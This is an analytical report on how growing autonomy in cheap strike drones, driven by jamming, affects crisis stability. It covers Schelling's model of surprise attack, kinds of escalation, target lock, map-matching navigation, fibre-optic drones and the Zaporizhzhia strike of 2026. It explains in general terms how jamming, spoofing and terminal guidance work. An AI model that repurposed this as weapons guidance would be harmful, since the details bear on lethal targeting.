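# Growing autonomy in cheap drones and its effect on crisis stability

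## Crisis stability and the degrees of autonomy in a drone

Cheap armed drones are uncrewed aircraft and boats that their users can afford to lose on every mission. Russia and Ukraine have launched them in large numbers since 2022, and many other states now buy or build them. Most need a radio link to an operator, satellite navigation, or both, and armies have learned to jam these signals with radio noise. Manufacturers have responded by moving parts of the operator's work into onboard software, so that a drone can finish its attack after losing the link. Analysts disagree about whether this makes crises between states more dangerous. Some expect accidents, hasty reactions and less human control over the use of force, while others point out that no pilot dies when a drone is lost, which removes one reason to retaliate.

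The dispute draws on a theory of crises from the 1950s and a much less settled vocabulary for what makes a weapon autonomous.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Few disputes between states are crises. *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis* (Woodhams and Borrie, 2018), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defines a crisis as a moment when a state sees a threat to its interests grow so serious that it must respond within a limited time, and fighting is likely but not inevitable. (UAV, short for unmanned aerial vehicle, is the military term for a flying drone.) Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or fears that the other is about to.

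The classic analysis is Schelling (1958), *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND Corporation paper in which the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players' expectations of each other could lead them into war. The version in Schelling (1980), a later edition of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other will, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

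Schelling gave a numerical example with two states, A and B, each of which can attack or hold back. If both hold back, there is peace and each gets 1. If one launches a surprise attack while the other holds back, the attacker gets 0.5 and the victim gets −0.5. If both attack, each gets 0.

| | B attacks | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | A 0, B 0 | A 0.5, B −0.5 |
| **A holds back** | A −0.5, B 0.5 | A 1, B 1 |

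Both governments value peace more than even a successful surprise attack, so if they are calm and know these payoffs, neither has a reason to fight. There may, however, be a chance, *p*, that B attacks although it should not. Schelling left the cause open. B's leaders may be irrational, A may have misread what they want, or somebody may launch the force by mistake. If A holds back, it gets 1 with probability 1 − *p* and −0.5 with probability *p*, an average of 1 − 1.5*p*. If A attacks, it gets 0.5 with probability 1 − *p* and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5 − 0.5*p*. The averages are equal at *p* = 0.5, so A does better to hold back when *p* is lower and to attack when it is higher. At *p* = 0.2, for example, holding back averages 0.7 and attacking 0.4, while at *p* = 0.6 the averages are 0.1 and 0.2.

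Past that point, A attacks in self-defence. B can make the same calculation, so it expects the attack and attacks too. Both end up with 0 although both wanted peace. This can happen even if A itself is perfectly reliable.

More generally, if a successful surprise attack gains the attacker *h* and costs the victim *h*, peace holds only while *p* stays below 1 − *h* on each side. If *h* is 0.5, the limit is 50 per cent. If *h* is 0.9, a 10 per cent chance of an unprovoked attack is enough to bring on a war. A new weapon can therefore do harm by making a first strike more rewarding, which raises *h*, or by making an attack that no government ordered more likely, which raises *p*. Woodhams and Borrie were worried about *h* when they wrote that future drones able to survive air defences might be used for a first strike, and that a rival fearing such a strike might attack first. Most of the concern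 about autonomy is about *p*.

Schelling started from the intuition that small fears feed on each other and grow, but his model produces this spiral only when each side has an imperfect warning system, which may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or miss a real attack. So long as both sides know the probabilities, fear either tips one of them over the limit or changes nothing. With imperfect warning and a given budget, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A state that grows more afraid will respond on less evidence, and so becomes more likely to go to war over a seagull. Its rival is then in more danger and lowers its own standard of evidence in turn. Both would be safer if both were less jumpy, but an agreement to that effect is hard to police because it depends on how long an officer will wait to be sure, which nobody can inspect from outside. Radar crews face a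 similar problem with decoy drones, cheap aircraft sent mainly to draw and exhaust air defences, except that decoys are meant to be mistaken for attacking planes.

These numbers are illustrative, and Schelling had in mind all-out war between nuclear powers, which is far more serious than a drone crashing in a field across the border. His account of brinkmanship, in the same book, connects the two better than the payoff table does. He argued that the brink is a slope that gets steeper further down, and is irregular enough that nobody on it can be sure of the risk of slipping, rather than a cliff edge where one stands firmly and decides whether to jump. He counted breaches of established limits, harassment and the introduction of new weapons among the steps that take a limited conflict further down the slope.

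### One strike, told three ways

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers significant. Researchers distinguish three kinds by what the state that crossed the line intended.

Suppose that A and B face each other across a disputed border. One evening a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that can wait over an area before it dives on a target, destroys a radar truck four kilometres inside B and kills two soldiers. Nobody doubts that A launched it.

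In one version, A's government chose the truck as the target because it wanted B to stop shelling a border town. It knew that B would see a strike on its own soil as a new stage of the conflict. This is deliberate escalation, in which a state widens or intensifies a conflict on purpose.

Suppose instead that A's commander chose to strike the truck but thought little of it. Drones had crossed the border in both directions for weeks, and the radar seemed like ordinary equipment. But the radar was part of the network that warns B of an attack on its missile forces, so to B its loss looked like the start of a much larger attack. This escalation is inadvertent because A struck on purpose but did not foresee that it would cross a threshold.

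In another case, nobody in A chose the truck. The crew sent the drone against a gun position on the near side of the border, but jamming cut off its satellite navigation, it drifted, and its software selected a vehicle that resembled the target. If the conflict grows from that mistake, the escalation is accidental. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), a paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also classes escalation from unauthorised acts as accidental, so a junior officer launching the drone without orders would belong here too.

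B sees the same burnt-out truck in each case. It may have to respond before anyone has examined the wreckage, and A's explanation is of limited use because a government that struck on purpose has good reason to blame a malfunction. Woodhams and Borrie expected that ruse to become more common with drones. If it does, honest explanations will be harder to believe.

The distinction matters because each kind needs a different remedy. A threat of retaliation may deter a deliberate strike, but it does nothing to prevent an error and makes the aftermath of one more dangerous. To prevent the inadvertent case, B would have to tell A beforehand what the radar is for, which would reveal a weakness to an enemy. Accidents call for testing, better navigation, limits on where the software may attack, and a staffed hotline. An example of inadvertent escalation is the American-led advance into North Korea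 in 1950, which was deliberate but was not expected to bring China into the war. An accidental case occurred in August 1940, when German bombers hit London by mistake. The British bombed Berlin the next night, and the exchange helped bring on the Blitz.

Most errors end less badly. In December 2017 an unarmed Indian drone crossed the disputed border with China after what India described as a technical failure. China protested that India had invaded its airspace, and diplomats settled the matter, as Woodhams and Borrie recount.

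Real incidents also mix the kinds, and autonomy adds a mixture of accident and decision. Suppose A's commander sends a drone that picks its own targets into an area near the border, knowing that it sometimes picks wrongly, and it strikes the truck by mistake. The strike is an accident by the usual definitions because nobody intended it, but the commander decided to accept the risk.

### The jobs that make up an attack

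A drone attack consists of several jobs. Someone or something must bring the drone to the area (navigation), look for possible targets (search), work out what the objects in view are (identification), pick one (choice of target), commit to hitting it (the decision to strike) and steer the drone onto it until impact (final steering, or terminal guidance). Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use a similar military sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They argue that a useful definition has to state which of these functions a machine performs, because a weapon can be autonomous in one and wholly dependent on people in another. They consider software that tracks an object a person has already identified much less troubling than software that finds the object on its own.

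A drone's jobs can be automated separately because they use different techniques. A satellite receiver and an autopilot can handle navigation. Search needs a camera and a flight pattern. Identification needs an image classifier, a program that learns from labelled pictures to sort objects into classes such as "truck" or "tank" and gives each guess a score. Choosing a target may take only a simple rule, such as preferring tanks to trucks, and the decision to strike can be a check that the score reaches a set minimum. For final steering, a tracker follows one patch of the image from frame to frame while the autopilot keeps that patch in the centre of the view.

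News reports often lump together three types of drone that divide the work differently between people and software. The Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia also uses, is a long-range, one-way attack drone. Its basic version flies to coordinates that people set before launch. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small aircraft whose operator sees through its camera. Some FPV drones now have a target lock, which is software that follows and steers toward an object the operator has chosen. A drone with autonomous target selection attacks objects that no person has individually approved.

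| Job | Shahed sent to coordinates | FPV drone with target lock | Drone with autonomous target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Machine | Operator | Machine |
| Search | People, before launch | Operator | Machine, within an area people set |
| Identification | People, before launch | Operator | Machine |
| Choice of target | People, before launch | Operator | Machine |
| Decision to strike | People, at launch | Operator, on locking | Machine, under rules people set |
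| Final steering | Machine, to a place | Machine, to an object | Machine, to an object |

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that writers generally treat autonomy as a spectrum, but these three are hard to place on one line. The Shahed may fly for hours without a pilot, but it does not choose its target. The FPV operator flies by hand almost the whole way and gives up control only for the last stretch. How long a drone flies without a pilot is separate from how freely it can choose a target, and the second matters more in determining who decided on an attack.

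Drones with different degrees of autonomy also fail in different ways. A Shahed with bad coordinates, or one whose receiver has accepted spoofed signals (false ones that make it compute the wrong position), hits the wrong place or crosses the wrong border. A target lock can slip from the chosen vehicle to the one beside it. A drone that selects its own targets can go wrong even when nothing breaks, by flying accurately to an ambulance that its classifier scored as an army truck.

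### In the loop, on the loop

The usual terms for human control describe a person's place in the weapon's decision cycle. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop supervises a weapon that proceeds by itself, and can stop it. *Warfare* (2026) compares the first arrangement to a pistol that fires only when somebody pulls the trigger, and the second to cruise control, which leaves the driver free to take over at any moment. Humans are out of the loop when a weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without human intervention or control.

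*Warfare* calls the difference between on and out of the loop generally one of degree. With drones, this is because a supervisor can veto an action only if the link works, there is enough time to step in and the supervisor is paying attention. If jamming cuts the link and the drone carries on, it has gone from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" without a change to its software. The supervisor's attention can't be assumed either. An essay on escalation in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, draws on aviation research to argue that people who only monitor a machine are bad at catching its rare errors and tend to trust it too much (automation bias).

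The term "human in the loop" also doesn't indicate when the person acted. Someone approves every Shahed strike, so in a sense there is a human in the loop, but the warhead may go off hours later, and whatever was at the target coordinates may have moved by then.

"Autonomous" is an even looser term. The United States Department of Defense applies it to a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if a supervisor could override it. Lundgren and Wood observe that this includes missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar signals, and landmines, some of which have existed for decades. Britain's defence ministry used a much narrower definition in 2017, which required a system to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". This let the ministry state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend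 to develop any; it has since softened the wording. A United Nations group of experts agreed in 2026 on a text for lethal systems that resembles the American one but adds that the system must be able to engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad as well, since many weapons built only to destroy equipment can kill people when debris from their targets falls on inhabited areas.

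Of the three drones in the table, only the one with autonomous target selection fits the American definition, and none fits the British one of 2017. Everyday usage is broader than either definition. The Forge essay calls remotely piloted drones "automated". *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) uses "last mile" autonomy for systems that make the final selection of a target within narrow limits set by people. It gives the example of a module from the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones, which the company advertises as keeping a drone's aim precise after communication fails. That description could apply to a module that selects a target or to one that only stays on a target an operator picked. A report that an "autonomous drone" struck something therefore does not establish the two most important facts, which are who or what chose the target and whether anyone could still have called off the attack.

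### Four routes to instability

The Forge essay groups machine errors with the misreading of those errors as hostile acts. It is better to separate them, because a state may know at once whose drone has hit it and still not know whether the owner meant it to. That gives four routes by which drones might destabilise a crisis:

1. Misengagement: a drone or an air-defence battery attacks something its user did not mean to attack, such as a friendly aircraft or an airliner, and the conflict grows from the mistake.
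2. Uncertain attribution: a government cannot establish who sent a weapon, or whether it went where it was meant to go, and responds to an intention that may not exist.
3. Shortened decision time: automated weapons and warning systems speed up events until leaders have to act before they can check what happened.
4. Lower barriers to using force: with no crew at risk, a government orders a flight or a strike that it would have refused to order with a piloted aircraft.

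## How jamming led to drones that steer themselves to the target

Most of the autonomy in cheap strike drones is there to deal with a weakness of radio control. An ordinary FPV drone flies away from its operator and toward the enemy, so its control signal is weakest and enemy jamming is strongest in the last seconds before impact.

### Why a small jammer beats a distant operator

A transmitter that radiates power *P* equally in all directions spreads it over a growing sphere. At distance *d*, each square metre receives *P* / (4π*d*²), so a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter of the power.

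Suppose an operator and a jammer transmit with equal power. The jammer is beside the target, 0.5 km from the approaching drone, and the operator is 10 km behind the drone. At the drone, the jammer's signal is (10 / 0.5)² = 400 times as strong as the operator's, so the operator would need 400 times the power to match it. Shortly after launch, when the drone was 0.5 km from the operator and 10 km from the jammer, the operator's signal was 400 times as strong as the jammer's. Operators therefore tend to have a good connection early in the flight and lose it near the target, when they most need it.

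By the same arithmetic, even a weak jammer can protect whatever is next to it. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies report based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200–300 metres around valuable equipment. Larger Russian systems disrupt much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers often cut off Ukrainian drones too.

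The operator's radio link to the drone gets worse as the drone descends. The radio signals that control small drones travel in nearly straight lines. On perfectly flat ground, an operator with a 2 m high antenna can reach a drone at an altitude of 100 m from about 47 km away, but a drone 1 m above the ground drops below the radio horizon at about 10 km. Trees, houses and hills block the signal sooner. Noise from a jammer near the target mainly drowns out the commands going to the drone, but an obstacle also cuts off the video coming back, so the operator can neither steer nor see. These obstacles don't block the jammer's signal in the same way, because the drone is flying straight toward it.

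Satellite navigation has the same weakness in an extreme form. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so the signal from a jammer of equal power 10 km from the drone would be about four million times as strong. If the jammer drowns out the satellite signals, the receiver detects that it has no position, and the drone can switch to another navigation method or hold its course. If the jammer instead sends fake satellite signals, known as spoofing, the receiver keeps supplying a false position and the autopilot steers the drone to the wrong place.

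In a crisis, a spoofed drone is more troubling than a jammed one because it can cross a border in steady flight, as if sent there deliberately. The defender may not have chosen where it went. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's president, said in December 2026 that electronic warfare can neither bring down a Shahed nor direct it to a particular area, according to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026).

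### Keeping the operator connected

The simplest response is to change frequency. A jammer that has to cover twenty channels at once puts only a twentieth of its power on the one the drone is using, which in the example cuts its advantage from 400 to 20. The American manufacturer Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when electronic warfare was hardly a concern. The X2 used fixed frequencies, so Russian forces could easily jam it in 2022. CSIS reports that Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine over the next two years while developing a more resistant model.

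Another method is to use a repeater, a second radio that passes the signal on from closer to the drone. If the repeater is half a kilometre from the drone, in the air or on the ground, the operator and the jammer are on equal terms. NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026) reports that Beskrestnov thinks Russia may have hidden repeaters in Kyiv to steer drones in real time. With either method, a person can do all the flying, choose the target and still break off the attack as long as the link holds, but a powerful enough jammer can still overwhelm it.

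Optical fibre replaces the radio link. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries commands and video as light, so there is no radio signal to jam, and a hill between drone and operator no longer blocks the connection. The Atlantic Council puts the range at over 30 km, with a clear picture all the way. The operator still performs every task in the attack and can turn the drone away a second before impact. This allows better human control than an ordinary radio link, which may fail near the end of the flight even when nobody is jamming it.

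Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. They helped to make Ukraine's position in the Russian region of Kursk untenable over seven months of fighting, until the Ukrainians withdrew in March 2025. That summer Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, acknowledged that Russia led in both the number and the range of such drones, as Euromaidan Press (2025) reported. Some anti-tank missiles have used a similar technique for decades, trailing guidance wires behind them. The drawbacks are that the spool takes up weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, and that the fibre can snag or break.

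### Finding the way by camera

Long-range drones can't trail a cable for 1,000 km, so when they lose satellite navigation they need another way to work out where they are. Increasingly, they compare the ground below with stored pictures.

Before launch, the crew loads reference images of the terrain along the route. In flight, a camera photographs the ground and the onboard computer searches for the stored image that matches. The match gives the drone's position, and the autopilot corrects the course. American Tomahawk cruise missiles have long used a more elaborate version of this method. According to Beskrestnov, the method now works on cheap hardware and, for basic orientation, with ordinary pictures from Google.

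Russia has fitted its system, Susanin, to the Geran-4 and Geran-5, jet-powered members of its Shahed family. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia’s Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation*, describes a route with a series of checkpoints. Between them the drone relies on inertial navigation, in which sensors measure each acceleration and turn, and a computer uses these measurements to update the drone's last known position. Small errors add up, so the estimate drifts until a camera match at a checkpoint corrects it. If the camera finds no match, the drone flies on to the next checkpoint by inertial navigation.

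The method works best where the ground has distinctive lines, such as streets, power lines or riverbeds. Water, steppe and snowfields offer almost nothing to match. Fog and darkness make it much less effective, and a flood, a felled forest or a new housing estate can make the reference pictures out of date. Russian sources claim that Susanin is accurate to within a few metres, but *Не реагирует на РЭБ* (2026), an article published on 3 December by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал and based on Beskrestnov's account, described it as still inaccurate and unfinished.

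With map matching alone, people still choose the target location before launch, as they do for a basic Shahed. Map matching might make crises slightly safer in one respect, because false satellite signals are less likely to lure a drone across a border if it also checks its position against the ground. But a government whose drone crosses anyway will find it harder to blame spoofing.

Ukraine uses the technique too. Its long-range drones have to cross a strip of jamming some 60 km wide along the Russian border. CSIS reports that their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints, which the drone's computer follows by comparing camera images with satellite and terrain data. But a pilot may still control part of a long flight. The Lyutyi drone has reportedly made up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, and one Lyutyi operator described a final approach flown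 mainly by hand to a target more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials declined to tell CSIS how the operator stays connected at that distance.

### The last few hundred metres

A map is of little use for hitting a truck, which may have moved since the crew marked its position. Target lock instead follows the target itself.

The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated its version to CSIS. The pilot finds a moving truck through the drone's camera and centres it in an enlarged part of the picture. When the pilot flicks a switch, a red square appears around the truck and the software takes over. The software has the usual tracker and autopilot, plus a neural network that keeps redrawing the truck's outline so that the tracker does not lose it. The company sells this as a module called TFL-1 for about $50–100.

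TFL-1 steers the drone for the final 400–500 metres, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. At that distance, the pilot can lock on to the target from just outside the 200–300 metre range of a portable jammer and hand over control before the link fails. At 100 km/h, the software would fly the drone for about 14 to 18 seconds.

The pilot's control after locking on depends on the link. With the VGI-9, a similar system, a pilot who still has a connection can nudge the drone toward a weaker part of a tank, but without a connection nobody can stop it. If a civilian car pulls up beside a targeted truck ten seconds before impact, the operator of a jammed drone with target lock cannot turn it away, as the operator of a fibre-optic drone could. The VGI-9 also has a cruise mode, which holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through a jammed area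 and the pilot can take over again. In this mode the drone does not attack anything by itself.

NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, makes software that works on the same principle. One of its founders told Ukraine's Arms Monitor (*Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*) that "autonomous control systems" describes such products better than "artificial intelligence", although some include a model that recognises military equipment.

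With those recognition models, the software also helps choose the target. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder for *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) that his system has a memory of what cars and motorcycles look like. If he marks a point from two or three kilometres away, the software adjusts the mark to the car. He chooses roughly what to hit, and the software selects the exact object. That selection makes no difference in an empty field, but it could determine who is killed in traffic.

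### Drones spent per hit

The military argument for these systems is that they hit their targets more often. CSIS's interviewees said that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Highly skilled pilots flying by hand managed 30–50 per cent. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of hitting, a unit uses an average of 1/*p* drones per hit.

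| | Hit rate | Drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Typical results by hand | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Highly skilled pilots by hand | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 |

This roughly agrees with the study's finding that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. It agrees less well with the study's summary that strikes became "three to four times more likely to succeed". That figure is right if the success rate started at 20 per cent, but from 10 per cent the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.

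These numbers should be treated with some suspicion because they come from soldiers and companies, some of whom sell the systems, and not from a controlled trial. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official predicted a hit rate of about 80 per cent for such drones, before there was much experience to base it on. Hits are also hard to confirm, because a drone that has lost its link to jamming can't send back a picture of what it hit. NORDA Dynamics had delivered more than 10,000 units of its software by late 2024, but its chief operating officer could say only that three tanks had "definitely" gone, along with many logistics targets. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reports both his account and the official's forecast.

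Even if autonomy improves hit rates much less than claimed, the modules would still be worth buying because they are so cheap. razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* puts the extra cost of autonomous guidance at about 10 per cent of the drone's price. The cost per hit is the price divided by the hit rate, so the module pays for itself once it improves the hit rate by a tenth, say from 20 to 22 per cent. If it doubles the rate, the low end of the range The Fourth Law claims, each hit costs 45 per cent less. Commanders who are short of pilots have another reason to want the module, since CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day.

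### Why fibre won in 2025

Neither army switched to target lock as quickly as those sums would suggest. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, reported in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that neither side had used drones with artificial intelligence at scale by early June 2025. Both had struggled with machine vision, the image-recognition software behind target lock, and had put their effort into producing more fibre-optic drones.

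A Ukrainian manufacturer who had spent almost two years testing such drones called the technology "raw". It usually worked on fixed-wing aircraft, which fly longer distances, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target to use it. The drones also had trouble following moving vehicles, and FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres. TFL-1 is supposed to take over at about that distance, so a pilot may see only a small blur when deciding what to lock onto.

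Russia had a similar experience with the Lancet-3, a loitering munition that received a lock-on mode in the second half of 2023. In footage published in late January 2024, a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The video does not show why it swerved. The tracker may have switched to a similar patch of the background, but a mechanical fault or a clumsy correction by the operator could look the same on video. Western experts doubted at the time how automated the Lancet was. A similar error near a busy road could kill people whom no one had chosen to attack.

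The manufacturer's account and the hit rate of 70–80 per cent may measure different things. If CSIS's interviewees were counting only drones that had reached the target area and locked on, their figure leaves out the drones lost on the way, which were the manufacturer's main complaint. The systems also varied a great deal. Ukrainian firms were selling dozens of them, and results from a good one on a clear day are little guide to how a poor one performs in fog. The Institute for the Study of War's judgement looks right for its date, since armies had good reason to buy a simple cable that worked rather than software that might work. But that judgement is now eighteen months old, and both technologies have developed since.

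### How common the systems are in late 2026

Fibre-optic drones have become much more common. Ukraine's army received 374,000 of them through its procurement agency in 2025, or about 31,000 a month. By April 2026 it had received more than 92 per cent of that number again, or over 86,000 a month (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*, 2026). Vivdych reported in September (*20% to 70%*, 2026) that fibre-optic models make up 70 per cent of the drones in use in Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The Russian manufacturer of the Knyaz Vandal drone claims to make up to 50,000 a month.

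Target lock has also spread, but it is harder to say how far because most public figures cover single contracts. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with some AI-based autonomy, about half a per cent of the nearly two million it ordered that year. The software company Auterion later undertook to supply 33,000 guidance modules by the end of 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*. Janes (2026) reported that in July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike drones with terminal guidance, funded by Germany. Those two contracts cover 83,000 modules and drones, equal to about 1 per cent of Ukrainian industry's annual capacity, which the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026) puts at more than 8 million FPV drones.

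The true share must be higher, perhaps much higher. Vyriy, one of Ukraine's largest FPV manufacturers, announced in September 2025 that its Vyriy-10 would come with TFL-1 as standard, and NORDA Dynamics was by then claiming tens of thousands of uses in combat. The founder of The Fourth Law, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, predicted that most frontline drones would have similar systems within six to nine months, or by June 2026. The published contracts don't show that this happened. Target lock now seems to be ordinary equipment in Ukraine, but probably still on a minority of drones.

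Russia publishes even less. The Lancet has had a lock-on mode for three years, and in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target that its operator has picked. Reuters confirmed in November 2025 that Russia was also using target lock, but there is no reliable count of the drones that have it.

Map matching is easier to trace through wreckage. Beskrestnov says Russia had it on the smaller Molniya, V2U and Lancet drones before the Gerans. Ukraine's military intelligence said on 5 October 2026 that it had found Susanin on an upgraded Geran-4 and a new version of the Geran-5. In November Kryzhanivska still described its mass production as a prospect, and Beskrestnov expects more drones and cheap cruise missiles with such systems in 2027. Ukraine's long-range drones already had map matching when CSIS did its interviews,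 and the defence ministry has since described it on medium-range ones. Both sides therefore use it regularly on drones that fly deep into enemy territory, although many of Russia's probably still lack it.

### Does jamming make autonomy inevitable?

There is a simple argument that jamming makes drones more autonomous. Radio fails near the target and satellite navigation fails over defended areas, so drones have to work without them. Each time jamming improves, software has to take over another of the operator's tasks.

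The attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 seems to support this. Beskrestnov said that one jamming system over the capital stopped Shaheds from using GPS and another cut off those under radio control, so the drones were now guiding themselves and hitting the city more or less anywhere. The authorities counted 29 jet-powered drones that day, which killed nine people and damaged apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy. Russian commanders decided to send the drones at a city, but if Beskrestnov is right, onboard systems steered them at the end. What the crews meant to hit is unknown. The scattered damage could have come from software that chose its own targets or from inaccurate map matching toward fixed ones.

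But the use of fibre-optic drones is strong evidence against the general claim. Under some of the heaviest jamming of the war, both armies kept the pilot, and they expanded their use of fibre faster than their use of software meant to make the pilot's link unnecessary. An army can respond to jamming by protecting the link, and at the front that has often been better value.

Fibre-optic drones aren't a complete substitute for autonomous ones. An officer in the Khartiia brigade told Ukrainska Pravda (*Drone shortages and severed links*, 2026) that the state supplied at most about a third of the fibre-optic drones that units needed, and component prices have risen sharply. Each drone also needs a pilot for the whole flight, and a pilot with a perfect link can still miss a moving car. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and the officers and officials whom CSIS interviewed wanted machines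 to replace people in combat wherever possible, which is a motive for autonomy that would remain even without jamming.

Range is the firmest limit on guiding drones by cable, since a cable reaches a few tens of kilometres and a Geran-5 flies 1,000. Beyond that reach, a drone without radio still doesn't need software that chooses targets if the target is fixed. People can select a refinery or a bridge before launch, and map matching can guide the drone to it. Moving targets, such as a fuel truck 150 km behind the front, are harder. The truck's coordinates will be out of date by the time the drone arrives, so either an operator needs a working link or the software has to find the truck.

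In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described how its drones that strike up to 200 km behind the front cope with jamming. An operator flies the drone to an assigned grid square, where software takes over, recognises military equipment and marks a target, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. The ministry says the software can tell real vehicles from decoys by their shape, surface and heat. Russian units have started painting trucks with zebra stripes to confuse it. Jamming creates the strongest pressure for autonomous target selection in these long-range strikes, and drones with this range can also reach well into a neighbouring country.

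## Drones reported to have chosen their own targets, 2024–2026

In the two best-known cases, both in Ukraine, a drone's software reportedly made the final choice of target. A Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and investigators had wreckage to examine. Ten Ukrainian drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024, but the public evidence is little more than a drone manufacturer's account.

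### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone was a Molniya, a small, cheap fixed-wing aircraft. It hit a wall and exploded before reaching its target, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), and the fragments killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times published the Ukrainian findings about the drone on 24 August.

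Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone*, a detailed summary of that article by an independent Russian news site, describes how the investigators think the drone worked. Before launch, an operator programs it to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. On the way, it can compare the ground with stored images to stay on course. Near the station, its software looks for a type of object it has been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks, and steers the drone at one of them.

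If that is right, people chose the petrol station and left the software to choose the tank. Russia was already attacking petrol stations in the area. The local outlet Regionews reported that a drone damaged one in Zaporizhzhia on 23 June, and *Russia Launches 151 Drones, Bombs Ukraine Overnight, Kills 3* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported that overnight attacks hit more in the south-east a week later. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cites analysts who worry that such weapons leave machines to decide what counts as a legitimate target. That worry doesn't quite fit this case, because a person had apparently decided before launch that a petrol station was an acceptable target.

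The strike was also not a misengagement, because the drone attacked the target its users intended but missed. If the steering had worked, the drone would have hit a propane tank at a petrol station, which could easily have killed more people.

### What the wreckage can prove

Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined the remains of this drone and other Molniyas that had struck the city. Their findings support different parts of the conclusion, and some are much stronger evidence than others.

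The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, so they could not have sent a pilot pictures by radio. The one that killed three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. A fibre-optic drone would not either, but it would carry a spool of cable, and Meduza's list of the findings doesn't mention one. This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drones at the end of their flights.

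The drone's silence and stored terrain images don't show that software chose the target. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could be just as silent and could use the same images to navigate.

The computer is also weaker evidence of autonomous targeting than headlines made it seem, because the same module can run map matching, a target lock or a program that selects targets. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules, small computers that the American chipmaker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars, mainly for robots and machine vision. Nvidia recognised the model from photographs. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* reported that Beskrestnov had found one a year earlier in a Shahed that he thought an operator could still guide by radio.

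So the case depends mostly on the code. The module was not encrypted, and the experts said they could read in its software which classes of object it was trained to recognise and attack, a list that a drone flying only to coordinates would not need.

Even so, the code shows only what the drone could do, which doesn't establish whether it chose a target on 6 July. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone selected a target on its final approach and then failed to avoid a building. Meduza describes a similar sequence, but as the investigators' view of how these drones generally work. Perhaps the software had detected a tank and steered towards it, hitting a wall it couldn't avoid. The drone may equally have hit the wall while still following its programmed course, before choosing a target. Investigators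 would need a record of what the software detected in the last seconds to determine which happened, and neither account mentions one.

It is also somewhat unclear which drone supplied which evidence. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two other wrecks, each containing an Nvidia module, but the remains of the drone that killed the three people do not appear in the article. The people who read the code work for or alongside Ukraine. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*.

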